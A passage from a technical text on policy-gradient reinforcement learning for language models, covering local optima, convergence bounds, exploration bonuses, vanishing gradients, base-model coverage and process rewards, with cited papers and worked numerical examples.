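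This detour requires partial credit, such as a reward for passing some of a program's tests. If every response earns either 1 or 0, J is the total probability of the correct responses, so any step that raises J makes a correct response more likely. But the correct responses that were already common gain the most, which can narrow the range of solutions the policy samples.

### A chain that the learner must cross

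When a task takes several steps, true local optima can appear even if the learner has a separate parameter for every situation. Bhandari and Russo give an example with N states in a row. The learner starts at the left end and moves left or right in each period. The penalty per period is 1 at the left end, 2 in any state in between, and 0 at the right end. If the task runs long enough, the best policy is to always move right. With 20 states, the total penalty for crossing is 1 + 18 × 2 = 37 (ignoring discounting), the same as for staying at the left end for 37 periods.

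The policy that always moves left is a local optimum. The gradient for each state is the product of how often the policy visits that state and how much better or worse moving right would be there. The learner never leaves the left end, so the gradient is zero for all the other states. At the left end, moving right once brings a penalty of 2 instead of 1, and the learner then comes straight back because the policy in the next state is still to move left. The gradient at the left end therefore favours staying.

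It stops being one if some runs begin further along the chain. In a run that begins next to the right end, moving right leads to a state with no costs, so the policy learns to move right there. Moving right then becomes worthwhile one state earlier, and the improvement spreads back to the start. Bhandari and Russo prove a general version of this result. The full problem has no bad stationary points (points with zero gradient) if three conditions hold. Runs must start from all the states that matter. The set of policies must be closed under policy improvement, which means that taking the best action in every state, judged by the current policy's values, gives another policy in the set. The one-step problem of choosing those actions must also have no bad stationary points. A set that contains every possible assignment of action probabilities to states meets the closure condition, but a set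 in which states share parameters may not, even if it contains the best policy.

For a language model, a later state is a partly written solution. Starting from one requires someone to supply the correct beginning, because the model rarely reaches such states by itself.

A softmax policy gives every action a nonzero probability, so it can only approach the policy that always moves left. The remaining chance of moving right helps little in practice. Bhandari and Russo point out that a policy that tends to move left can be expected to take exponentially many periods to reach the right end, and that the gradient can also be exponentially small.

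The learning signal becomes very weak in a chain without costs, like the combination lock but with 20 steps. If the policy starts with a 50% chance of choosing the right action at each step, its chance of success, J, is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. The gradient for the right action's logit at any step is J times the probability of the wrong action, which is 1/2²¹, or about 0.0000005. All these components are positive, so the policy isn't at a local optimum. Even so, with exact gradients and a learning rate of 1, it takes about 120,000 updates to leave the plateau.

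When training uses sampled runs instead, a learner that updates after every run goes about a million runs, on average, before its first success, and its policy doesn't change until then. That success raises the probability of the right action from 50% to 73% at all 20 steps, which raises the chance of success to about one in 530. An observer who stopped training after half a million runs might conclude that the policy was stuck in a local optimum. More randomness would not have helped, because a policy with even odds at each step is already as random as possible.

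### How fast exact gradients converge

The main convergence theorems for softmax policies assume a table with a separate logit for each action in each state. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) reviews earlier results, including a theorem by Alekh Agarwal and three co-authors that training converges to the best policy with exact gradients and a small enough learning rate. The theorem requires that runs can start in any state, and it does not establish how long convergence takes.

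Jincheng Mei and three co-authors added a bound on the number of steps training needs to come within ε of the best possible value. The bound is proportional to 1/ε. The two-response example behaves the same way near the end of training, when the remaining error shrinks at a rate proportional to its square, so halving it roughly doubles the total number of steps. But the bound also contains a factor of 1/c², where c is the lowest probability that the best action has in any state at any time during training. If c is 0.001, this factor multiplies the bound by a million.

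Li and colleagues prove that this can be a serious problem. They construct an environment with at most three actions per state and give the learner every advantage. It knows the exact gradient, starts with equal probabilities for all actions, and is equally likely to begin a run in any state. Even so, if the discount factor γ is above 0.96, the learning rate η is below (1 − γ)²/5 and the number of states S is large enough, training needs at least

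(c₁/η) · S^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

steps before its average shortfall drops to 0.07, with rewards between −1 and 1. Here c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The exponent itself grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter.

The environment is an extended chain in which delays compound. Each main state takes at least about as long to improve as the time taken by the state two places before it, raised to the power of 1.5. If the first two take 1,000 steps and we ignore constants, the third takes at least about 32,000, the fifth 5.6 million and the seventh 13 billion. The softmax formula suggests that this happens because the right action in a state has a below-average value until the states it depends on have improved, so each update lowers its logit. The longer this continues, the rarer the action becomes, and rarer actions take longer to recover.

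This failure does not come from a lack of exploration, since an exact gradient includes every action in every state. Premise 3 holds at the start, when the policy tries all actions equally often, yet training still exceeds any budget. The theorem is a worst-case result, so it does not show that ordinary tasks behave this way. But it means good initial coverage alone does not guarantee that policy gradients will succeed in reasonable time.

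The natural policy gradient, a different update rule, avoids this problem. For softmax policies, it removes the factor πₐ, so a rare response's logit rises as fast as that of a common response with the same reward. In the two-response example, where the better response starts with a probability of one in a million, the two become equally likely after about 28 steps instead of a million. Li and colleagues report that the number of steps this method needs is at most proportional to 1/((1 − γ)²ε), regardless of the number of states, and they describe PPO as a related method.

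### Noisy updates that commit too early

The best update rule can change when gradients are estimated from samples, as they are in real training, rather than computed exactly. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) find in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* that methods that speed up training with exact gradients cannot easily do so with sampled ones without harmful side effects or impractical assumptions. They explain this with the "committal rate", which concerns how quickly a method settles on an action that it keeps sampling.

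A policy can get stuck even when the expected reward has no local optimum. In a small example, the policy chooses between two responses with rewards 1 and 0.5, starting with even odds. The learner samples one response at a time and estimates the natural gradient by dividing the reward by the probability of the sampled response, without subtracting a baseline. With a learning rate of 1, sampling the worse response three times in a row at the start raises its probability from 50% to 73%, then 84%, then 91%. The probability of the better response then falls exponentially for as long as the learner doesn't sample it. In about 24% of runs the learner never samples it, however long training lasts.

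REINFORCE takes smaller steps as the probability of one response approaches 1. When it samples the worse response, that response's logit rises by α × 0.5 × (1 − π), where π is the response's current probability. With α = 1, the probability of the better response is still about 1/t after t samples of the worse one in a row. These probabilities add up to infinity, as they do for the rule that explores with probability c/n, so the learner is certain to sample the better response eventually, even without programmed exploration. The natural-gradient learner may never sample it, because there the probability falls exponentially and so has a finite sum.

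A baseline can make the faster method safe as well. If the learner subtracts J from the reward, the worse response in this example always scores below zero, so sampling it makes it less likely. Mei, Chung and colleagues (2023) prove that natural policy gradients with such a baseline converge to the best policy from sampled data, and that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/t (*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*).

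Guarantees for the ordinary gradient have become steadily more general. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2024) proved in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* that it converges to the best policy at a rate of 1/t in bandits, which are problems with a single decision and a fixed set of actions. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2025) showed in *Small steps no more* that any constant learning rate leads to the best policy in bandits with probability 1.

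*REINFORCE Converges to Optimal Policies with Any Learning Rate* (Robertson, Chu et al., NeurIPS 2025) extends the result to tasks with several steps and a fixed maximum length. The paper proves that REINFORCE samples every action infinitely often, whereas earlier results guaranteed this for only two actions. It also drops the assumption that no two actions have the same average reward, which would rarely hold when rewards are 0 or 1 and many responses are wrong.

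This is the strongest theoretical support for the popular claim so far, because plain REINFORCE explores enough without any help. It is consistent with the example of premature commitment, which involves a different update whose steps stay large as the policy becomes more certain. It is also consistent with the exponential lower bound of Li and colleagues, because a guarantee of eventual success doesn't limit how long success takes. For example, REINFORCE will solve the chain of 20 even choices with probability 1, but only after about a million runs without any progress.

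A response that is sampled infinitely often can still be sampled extremely rarely. Suppose that in the example with two responses, REINFORCE has sampled only the worse one for the first t steps. With α = 1, the expected number of samples of the better one reaches about one by step 2.7t. With α = 10, the early updates make the policy favor the worse response more strongly, and reaching the same expected number takes until about step 22,000t. Any constant learning rate works in the limit, but the choice can determine whether training succeeds in a practical amount of time.

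Robertson and colleagues' result, like the guarantee for Q-learning, covers only the tabular case, where each state has its own parameters. It therefore does not carry over to language models, which use the same weights for every prompt.

### Training on older samples

Training on samples from an older copy of the policy can shorten the plateau at a mediocre response, although fresh samples are often thought essential to policy-gradient training. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, study a version of REINFORCE that samples from a frozen copy of the policy for S gradient steps before updating the copy. With S = 1, this is ordinary REINFORCE. When S is large, each round of S steps resembles a common way of training language models, in which developers generate many responses, weight or filter them by reward, and fine-tune the model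 on the result.

If a stage runs long enough, the policy approaches a target that multiplies each response's old probability by its reward and divides by J. The best response has an above-average reward, so its probability always rises. In the earlier example with rewards 1, 0.5 and 0.1, an ordinary gradient step lowered the best response's probability from 1% to 0.98%, but a complete stage raises it to 2.1%. Each stage doubles its odds against the mediocre response, and after ten stages its probability is about 92%.

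Wang and colleagues prove that the method converges to the best policy for any fixed S, as long as all rewards are positive and the learning rate times the highest reward is below 4. For any S, the error eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t, so S mainly affects how long training takes to reach that phase. Suppose there are K responses, at least three, and the best one starts with a small probability x. Ordinary REINFORCE then needs at least on the order of 1/x^(K−1) steps. With S on the order of 1/x, the method needs at most on the order of (1/x)·log(1/x) steps. For three responses and x = 0.001, these bounds are a million and about 7,000 steps, ignoring constants.

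The difference is so large because ordinary REINFORCE first makes the best response much rarer. As the second-best response becomes dominant, the probability of the best one falls from x to the order of x^(K−1), and training then has to raise it again from that lower level. In one simulation, the best response had a reward of 1, the next 0.7 and all others 0.3. Ordinary REINFORCE improved quickly and then stayed about 0.3 below the optimum for a long time, while the version with S = 512 came close to the optimum.

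The calculations assume infinitely many samples, so even a one-in-a-million response contributes to every update. A finite batch would usually not contain that response. Older samples therefore help with a plateau caused by the update rule, but the learner still has to find the best response. Wang and colleagues also limit their proofs to bandits and leave open which of their results hold for real language models.

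### When a bonus for randomness removes local optima

Adding an entropy bonus to the reward changes the training objective, which may then have fewer local optima. *Behind the Myth of Exploration in Policy Gradients* (Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst, 2024) gives two conditions for the bonus to work. The new objective should have a single peak and no other stationary points, so that small steps lead to the peak. The policy at that peak should also earn nearly as much of the original reward as the best policy does.

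Bolland and colleagues illustrate the conditions with a car in a landscape with two valley floors. The car starts on the higher floor and must cross a hill to reach the lower one, where rewards are larger. The policy has only two parameters, one for how strongly it steers towards the target and one for how much noise it adds, so they can map the whole objective. Without a bonus, the objective has two peaks, with returns (total discounted rewards) of 71.8 and 62.2. They then add a bonus either for visiting varied positions or for choosing varied actions. The table gives the return, excluding the bonus, of the policy at each peak.

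| Bonus | Weight | Return at the highest peak | Return at the other peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71.8 | 62.2 |
| Varied positions | 0.05 | 71.8 | 62.1 |
| Varied positions | 0.1 | 71.7 | no other peak |
| Varied positions | 1 | 68.6 | no other peak |
| Varied actions | 0.01 | 71.4 | 61.9 |
| Varied actions | 0.1 | 69.1 | 58.6 |
| Varied actions | 0.5 | 64.1 | no other peak |

A moderate bonus for varied positions removes the local optimum with almost no loss in performance. A bonus for varied actions also removes it at the highest weight tested, but the remaining peak is then hardly better than the old local optimum. Language-model training normally uses the action bonus, as entropy over the next token. The position bonus is harder to compute because the trainer has to estimate how often the policy visits each state. Bolland and colleagues estimated this by running repeated simulations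 for every parameter setting, which they say would not scale to complex problems.

No exploration bonus can be guaranteed to both remove local optima and leave the best policy unchanged in every environment. Bolland and colleagues derive this from a 1999 theorem by Andrew Ng and two co-authors. A bonus that never changes the best policy, whatever the environment, also leaves the original local optima in place, so removing them requires a bonus that suits the particular task or sacrifices some reward. One compromise is to vary the bonus's weight during training, for example by starting with a large bonus and gradually reducing it.

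A bonus can help even when there is no local optimum to remove. In a second example, a learner walks along a corridor of 15 tiles and receives a reward only at the far end. The return has a single peak, at the policy that always moves right. But when the policy mostly moves left, a batch of eight runs almost never contains a success, so the estimated gradient is almost always zero. A bonus for varied actions or positions gives the learner something to improve before it reaches the reward, and makes updates more likely to move the policy in the right direction.

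In the chain of 20 even choices, the action bonus has the opposite effect, creating a local optimum in a problem that had none. Entropy is highest at even odds, so the bonus gives no initial push and penalises any move away from them. With a weight of 0.001 per step, the penalty balances the success signal when the right action has a probability of about 50.05% at each step. The chance of success there is still about one in a million, and any small change lowers the combined objective. Solving the chain would score far higher, but exact gradients starting from even odds no longer reach that solution. Training on samples could still reach it through a lucky success.

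### Smoothing by random actions

Even without a bonus, a random policy smooths the objective. If a robot's controller adds random noise to every action, its expected reward is an average of the rewards for nearby actions. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024) show in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* that for normally distributed noise, this averaging follows the equation that describes how heat spreads. More noise corresponds to letting the heat spread for longer, which flattens small bumps first.

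They prove that, for a single state, a policy with some noise cannot be at a strict local optimum with respect to its average action and amount of noise together. Unless the objective is completely flat, some small change to one or both improves it. The result does not carry over to a whole task, because an improvement in one state may conflict with an improvement in another.

Smoothing can also remove the peak that training should find. Suppose the reward has a broad, bell-shaped peak of height 0.6 and width 1, and a narrow one of height 1 and width 0.01 far away. Smoothing with normally distributed noise of width σ multiplies the height of a peak of width w by w/√(w² + σ²). With σ = 0.005, the narrow peak has a height of 0.89 and remains the highest. With σ = 0.1, its height falls to 0.10, while the broad peak stays at about 0.60. In this example, the narrow peak remains the highest only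 if σ is below about 0.013. Heavy smoothing favours broad peaks over high ones, so it helps when the local optima are narrow and the best policy tolerates small errors.

Wang and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged hopper to stand, using four noise levels and five random seeds for each. Training succeeded when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05 or 0.5. It failed at 0.005, which left the objective too rough, and at 5, which smoothed away the solution. On a simulated double pendulum, policy gradients found a stabilising policy from a starting point already close to one.

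Policy-gradient methods failed to balance a flying robot that flips and falls if its two propellers produce even slightly unequal force. The best policy therefore sits on an extremely narrow peak. When Wang and colleagues started training from that policy, performance collapsed after one round of updates and never recovered. Exploration could not have found a better starting point.

Randomness in generating text can favour a worse method that tolerates errors. Suppose an excellent solution needs 1,000 tokens to be exactly right, while a simpler method needs 50 and earns half the reward. If sampling adds a 1% chance of error to each token, the long solution succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts, and the simpler one earns about 0.30 on average. At 0.01% per token, the long solution earns about 0.90 and the simpler one 0.50. A trainer who raises the temperature to encourage exploration may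 therefore change which solution training favours, and would have to lower it again before training would favour the better one.

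## What happens when the base model almost never succeeds

When rewards are either 0 or 1, a group of samples that all fail gives a gradient of zero. If the model is right once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 samples contains a success about 1.6% of the time, so the trainer generates about 63 groups for each one that teaches the model how to succeed.

Punishing wrong responses doesn't make up for the lack of correct ones. If a wrong response has a probability of one in a million, and training can change its score without changing the others, eliminating it multiplies the probability of every other response, right or wrong, by only 1.000001, so the model still has to guess among the rest.

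A success rate of one in 1,000 is workable with a large training set, because a batch of 512 such prompts with 16 samples each contains about eight successes. At one in a million, fewer than 1% of batches contain even one success.

### Small gradients under perfect exploration

One might expect the difficulty to disappear if the trainer could average over every possible response. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, show that it does not. They prove that for any prompt x,

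‖∇J(x)‖ ≤ 6 · L · G · σ^(2/3)

Here J(x) is the expected reward on prompt x, L is the number of tokens in the response, and G limits how fast the model's token scores can change with its weights. σ is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's responses. If the model's responses almost always get the same reward, whether high or low, σ is close to zero and the gradient must be too.

With rewards of 0 and 1 and a success rate of p, σ is √(p(1 − p)). The factor σ^(2/3) is 0.63 when p is one half and 0.1 when p is 0.001. The gradient can shrink much faster than this ceiling. In the one-weight example from the first section, the average step is proportional to p(1 − p), so it is 250 times smaller when p is 0.001 than when p is one half.

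A higher learning rate enlarges the updates from all prompts by the same factor, so prompts with tiny gradients still contribute almost nothing relative to other prompts. Adam, a common optimiser that rescales each update, has the same limitation.

Supervised training on a known correct response avoids this problem. If the model gives that response probability π, supervised training raises its score by an amount proportional to 1 − π, which is close to 1 when the response is rare. The policy gradient multiplies that amount by π, which makes it close to 0. For a simplified linear model, Razin and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning takes time of at least order 1/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the reward, while supervised training takes at most order log(1/σ). At a success rate of 0.001, 1/σ² is about 1,000 and log(1/σ) is about 3.5.

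To rule out poor exploration as the cause, the researchers used classification tasks with so few possible labels that they could calculate the exact gradient. They first trained each model to spread its probability over several labels per example. Then, for some examples, they rewarded only a label they had left out of that initial training. Reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, while supervised training reached one quickly.

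The same pattern appeared in text generation. In three of the seven datasets in the GRUE benchmark, many prompts had a low average reward with almost no variation. One of the three was NarrativeQA, which asks questions about a passage. The pretrained model often continued the passage instead of answering, so nearly all its responses scored equally badly. Reinforcement learning alone reached an average training reward of 0.10. Higher learning rates, higher temperatures and entropy bonuses all produced lower rewards, but supervised training beforehand raised the reward to 0.54.

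The supervised phase could be short. With 40% of the usual steps and labels for 1% of the prompts, the final reward was 96% of what the full phase achieved. The models, GPT-2 and T5-base, were small, and Razin and colleagues leave larger ones to future work. Still, the result suggests that the pretrained model could learn the task easily and that reinforcement learning was a poor way to start teaching it.

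### A model in which a solution certainly exists

When training fails on a real language model, it is hard to tell whether any setting of its weights could have solved the problem. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) avoids this difficulty by studying a simpler model that is known to be capable of solving every prompt.

The model writes a response of N tokens, choosing each from k possibilities. It scores each candidate token with a weighted sum, ⟨w, φ⟩, of features φ that describe the prompt, the tokens so far and the candidate. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. Training changes only the weights w, which is like training only the last layer of a language model. Each prompt has exactly one correct response.

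The margin condition requires that some weight vector w* of length 1 scores the correct next token at least γ higher than any other token at every position, as long as the earlier tokens are correct. Here γ is a margin, not a discount factor, and no feature vector is longer than 1. Multiplying w* by a large number makes the correct response almost certain. With k = 10, N = 8 and γ = 0.1, multiplying by 100 gives it a probability of at least about 99.7%.

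Premise 1 of the popular claim therefore holds. Premise 2 holds too, because the reward is 1 for the correct response and 0 for everything else. Any failure must come from the sampling, the updates or the budget.

The training method is a variant of REINFORCE that draws its responses from a separate sampling policy, which may use the base model. Suppose that throughout training this policy gives the correct response a probability of at least α on a share f of the prompts. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that after T updates, the trained model's average probability of answering such a prompt correctly falls short of 1 by at most about

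1 / (f · α · γ² · T)

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With f = 1, α = 0.01 and γ = 0.1, reaching 99% takes about a million updates, each with one sample.

Another version needs far fewer reward queries, meaning requests to score a response. It tries the current model first. If that fails, it samples from an even mixture of the base model and uniform guessing until it finds a success or reaches a limit. It needs about (1/α + 1/ε)/γ² reward queries, where ε is the allowed error, which comes to 20,000 in the same example. So when the base model succeeds at a reasonable rate, policy gradients can make it reliable with a reasonable number of reward queries.

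### The likelihood quantile

The error over all prompts depends on those where the base model does worst. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu measure this with the likelihood quantile. Write q(y* | x) for the base model's probability of giving the correct response y* to prompt x. Then

Q(ε) = sup { α : P( q(y* | x) ≤ α ) ≤ ε }

Q(ε) is roughly the base model's lowest probability of success on any prompt once we set aside the hardest fraction ε of prompts. Suppose the model succeeds with probability 0.2 on 90% of prompts, 0.001 on another 8%, and one in 100 million on the last 2%. A trainer who accepts an error of 15% can ignore the two harder groups, so Q(0.15) is 0.2 and a success takes about five samples. For an error of 5%, Q is 0.001 and a success takes about 1,000 samples. For an error of 1%, the trainer has to include the hardest group, where a success takes about 100 million samples.

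Reaching error ε takes at most about (1/Q(ε) + 1/ε)/γ² reward queries. The 1/Q(ε) term can't exceed k^N, because uniform guessing finds the correct response in about k^N tries whatever the base model does. A matching lower bound shows that on some tasks, every algorithm that uses the base model and outcome rewards needs roughly 1/(Q(ε)γ²) queries, even if it explores much more effectively than REINFORCE. If the base model is no better than uniform guessing on the prompts that matter, the number of queries grows as k^N, exponentially in the length of the response.

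Better pretraining can't always solve this problem, even though the base model only has to be somewhat better than guessing. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu show that, in the worst case, any pretraining method given fewer than about 1/(γ²ε) labelled examples can end up with a likelihood quantile no higher than k^−N. With many more examples than that, ordinary supervised training already achieves error ε. On the hardest tasks, then, the base model is either already accurate or succeeds too rarely for reinforcement learning to improve it.

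Real base models often fall between random guessing and reliable success. Codex, for example, solved one of the programming problems in the first section about once in 200 attempts, far more often than random tokens would. Reinforcement learning can therefore still be useful in practice, despite the worst-case bound. The bound identifies the prompts on which an outcome reward is likely to be useless, and a trainer can look for them before training by sampling from the base model.

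### What "outside the support" means

Researchers often describe this barrier by saying that reinforcement learning cannot take a model outside the support of its base model. In probability theory, the support is the set of outcomes with nonzero probability. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so every response within the length limit is technically in the base model's support.

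Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu use the term "support" more loosely. A prompt is on the support if the base model's probability of a correct response shrinks no faster than polynomially with the response length N, for example as 1/N². It is off the support if that probability is not much better than k^−N, where k is the number of possible tokens at each position. With k = 10 and N = 100, 1/N² is one in 10,000 and k^−N is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

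For a particular model and budget, the line between on and off the support is less sharp. One experiment used a small model of this kind, trained on synthetic prompts clustered around 32 points, with responses of 128 tokens and 32 choices for each token. A point counted as off the support if the base model's probability of the correct response was below 10⁻¹². Uniform guessing would succeed with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁹³, so a base model could beat it by more than 100 orders of magnitude and still count as off the support. The training run drew about four million samples, so even a probability just under 10⁻¹² left almost no chance of a direct success.

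Four of the 32 points were off the support, and outcome rewards did not noticeably raise the probability of the correct response on any of them. Since all prompts share the same weights, training on the other 28 might have helped, but evidently not enough. Little could carry over between points in this design because they lie in unrelated directions. What does carry over is mainly how each token depends on the previous one.

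Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also looked for the barrier in real models. They sampled 64 responses to each problem in Math-500, a set of 500 maths problems, from Qwen3-8B-Base and from Qwen3-8B, its post-trained successor. The successor had the higher likelihood quantile for most values of ε, but both estimates were zero when ε was small enough, because each model failed all 64 attempts on some problems. They conclude that post-training did not extend the model's support.

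This is weak evidence for such a strong conclusion. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 53% chance of failing 64 times in a row, so an estimate of zero does not rule out a success rate that training could easily use. The decoding settings also discarded unlikely tokens, which can hide rare solutions. Finally, the comparison is between a base model and a finished product, so it does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

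### Rewarding every token

If the learner gets feedback before it finishes a response, the number of attempts it needs may no longer grow exponentially with the response's length. Suppose that after each token, a process reward gives 1 if everything so far matches the correct response and 0 otherwise. The learner can then try alternatives for the first token until one earns a 1, keep it, and move on to the second.

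With intermediate rewards, guessing uniformly among k possible tokens takes k tries per position on average, or N·k for a response of N tokens. Without them, it takes k^N on average. For k = 10 and N = 8, that is 80 tries with intermediate rewards and 100 million without. The full bounds of Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu combine these counts with factors that both bounds share. With a margin of 0.1 and an allowed error of 1%, process rewards need about 18,000 queries and outcome rewards about 10 billion, ignoring constants and logarithms.

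A base model can reduce the search further, even if it rarely gets a complete response right. It only has to give each correct token a reasonable probability when the tokens before it are correct. For the 100-token answer from the first section, with a probability of 0.5 per token, a search with process rewards needs about 200 tries instead of about 10³⁰. Uniform guessing at each position would be slow even with perfect feedback, because real vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens.

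In the synthetic experiment, process rewards raised the average probability of a correct response on the four points where outcome rewards had failed. Overall test error also kept falling after the error with outcome rewards had levelled off.

This theory depends on a process reward that identifies the correct next token at every position for every training prompt. Anyone who can query it can recover the whole solution one token at a time, so it contains as much information as an answer key with full working. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu assume that such a reward is available and leave open how to learn one efficiently.

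For real problems with many valid solutions, even defining the right reward is difficult. A rule that accepts a partial response whenever some continuation leads to a correct answer would accept almost anything, because a language model can nearly always write "that was wrong, let me start again" and then solve the problem. A useful process reward has to measure whether a step makes success more likely, and that depends on what the model can do next.

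Small errors in the reward also accumulate. Suppose the reward always accepts the correct token but also accepts 1% of wrong ones. With ten equally likely candidates, the first token it accepts is correct about 92% of the time. The learner gets through eight positions without a mistake about half the time, and through 100 positions about once in 5,500 attempts. An outcome reward can catch the bad responses at the end, but the number of attempts needed again grows exponentially with response length, with a smaller base.

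*Let's Verify Step by Step*, which released a large dataset of step-by-step labels, PRM800K, showed that feedback on each step can improve mathematical reasoning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which describes that work, cautions that process rewards are harder to collect than outcome rewards and, if badly specified, easier for a model to exploit.

### Reward queries and computing time

So far, we have counted sampling and grading as one expense because each sample required one reward query. But their costs can differ greatly. If writing a response costs a tenth of a cent and an expert charges $10 to grade it, then 10,000 responses cost $10 to write and $100,000 to grade. For maths problems with known answers, grading is almost free, so most of the cost is in writing the responses.

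*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) measures data and computation separately. It measures data by the number of reward queries, and computation by the number of requests to a "sampling oracle", which returns one response to a given prompt along with d numerical features describing it. A weak oracle samples only from the base model, while a strong oracle samples from any policy the learner could represent. With either oracle, the learner cannot list all possible responses and pick the best one.

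Their learner maximises expected reward minus β times a penalty for drifting away from the base model. The best policy for this objective is

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β )

where π₀ is the base model. The coverage coefficient C is the largest factor by which π* raises the probability of any response. Roughly, it is the number of samples a trainer has to draw from the base model before a highly rewarded response turns up by chance.

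If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this objective limits C to exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 for β = 0.1. With that limit, a correct response that the base model gives once in a billion attempts will appear at most once in about 45,000 attempts under the best possible policy. Longer training will not make that response common unless the trainer weakens the penalty.

Online DPO, a standard method that fits the policy to reward differences between pairs of responses, explores passively because it only scores samples from its current policy. In the worst case, it needs about as many reward queries as the coverage coefficient. XPO, an earlier algorithm, adds an exploration bonus to the same training objective. When reward differences are linear in the d features, XPO needs only about d²/ε² reward queries, however poor the coverage is.

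This saving is possible because bad responses can be informative. Suppose the reward is an unknown combination of two features. If there is no noise, the learner can work out how much each feature counts from the scores of a few suitably different responses, even if all of them are poor. It can then recognise the best response without having seen its reward.

Recognising a good response is not the same as producing one, however. Foster and colleagues prove that coverage limits computing cost even where it does not limit data cost. Unless a learner scores at least an eighth of all possible responses, the number of samples it must draw in the worst case is of the order of

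min { exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C }

The construction behind this bound has a single prompt with one good response, which the learner has to find. The learner can search for weights that make the response likely, which takes time exponential in d, or it can sample from the base model until the response appears, which takes about C samples. With enough features and a small enough β, the learner has to draw about C samples whatever exploration strategy it uses.

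### How SpannerSampling separates the two costs

SpannerSampling, an algorithm from the same paper, keeps reward queries low, but its computation grows with coverage. It first draws many pairs of responses from the base model and compares their features. If a pair differs in a way that earlier pairs have not covered, the algorithm queries both rewards and adds the pair to a small collection called the "spanner". Otherwise it discards the pair without scoring it. For instance, if the spanner already covers differences in length, another pair that differs only in length adds little information about the reward. The number of scored pairs depends on the number of features and the required precision, so drawing more samples doesn't require more reward queries.

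In the second phase, the algorithm fits a linear model of the reward to these scores. It then draws new responses from the base model and is more likely to accept those with higher predicted rewards, ignoring predictions about differences that the spanner does not cover. It queries the rewards of the accepted responses, refits the model and repeats. Foster and colleagues prove that the number of reward queries does not depend on coverage, while the number of samples grows in proportion to C and also depends on the required precision.

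The final policy uses the same kind of filter, so each answer can require on the order of C samples from the base model. SpannerSampling thus finds good responses without training the base model to produce them directly. A developer could fine-tune the model on those responses, but the theorem does not cover that step.

Foster and colleagues show that if a learner collects all its rewards with policies from the original class, a better training objective can't in general put the exploration into the weights so that sampling takes little compute. Any method that picks its next policy from the class by minimising a loss, such as XPO, has this restriction, whatever the loss is.

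Their proof encodes a hard logic problem in the features. Each response stands for a clause of a formula, and each setting of the weights stands for an assignment of true and false. A policy in the class almost always gives a useless null response unless its weights satisfy a large share of the clauses, so the learner must nearly solve the logic problem to explore at all. Under a standard assumption that such problems take exponential time, no algorithm of this type can keep the number of reward queries polynomial in d, 1/β and the required precision, even if the number of samples and the running time may also grow polynomially with exp(1/β). SpannerSampling avoids this limit because it filters samples from the base model, and no single policy in the class needs to produce the resulting mixture of responses.

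This result applies to policies with a fixed set of features, chosen to be the worst case. It doesn't imply that exploration bonuses fail on ordinary language tasks, where changing the weights also changes the features.

### Problems that share structure

The lower bounds for outcome rewards show only that some hard tasks exist. The bound of Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu requires a feature space with at least k/γ² dimensions, which is enough for many prompts to have almost nothing in common. If prompts have something in common, success on one can make success on another more likely, so a trainer may never need to sample a solution to the hardest prompt from the base model.

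Suppose one unknown rule determines every token of every correct response, there are 1,000 candidate rules, and each token has ten possible values. Guessing a correct eight-token response at random takes about 100 million attempts. If the training set also contains one-token problems, a correct guess on one of those takes about ten attempts and rules out roughly 90% of the candidates. Three such successes, or about 30 attempts, are enough to identify the rule. A learner that represents the rule can then solve the eight-token problems without first guessing a correct eight-token response.

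Foster and colleagues describe a case where the learner can exploit structure within a single response. They assume that a model of the same token-by-token form as the base model can represent the best policy for their penalised objective. The value of a partial response is then a linear function of its features, apart from a shift that doesn't affect the choice of the next token. A learner that can restart from any partial response can estimate these values from outcome rewards alone, working backwards from the last token, and so in effect build its own process reward. The computation needed then depends on coverage for single tokens. If the best policy at most doubles the probability of each token, this coverage is at most 2, while coverage for a complete response of N tokens can be 2^N.

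Choosing which prompts to train on can reduce the number of responses the trainer must generate, but it does not remove the barrier. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies an algorithm that repeatedly trains on prompts its current models get wrong. Suppose the base model writes the correct reasoning at least once in C attempts, d measures the complexity of the set of models, and ε is the allowed error. The number of responses generated then falls from about dC/ε to about dC + d/ε. With d = 100, C = 1,000 and ε = 1%, it falls from 10 million to 110,000, ignoring logarithms. The theorem requires the base model to reach this success rate on every prompt, and the algorithm gives up on prompts where it does not.

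The sequel, *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026), gets past the barrier for one family of tasks. In these tasks, the model has to track a state through T steps, and the same unknown rule updates it at each step. Keeping a running total modulo 7 is a simple example. Any ten consecutive steps of a 1,000-step problem are themselves a complete problem, so a learner can become reliable on short blocks and then join them.

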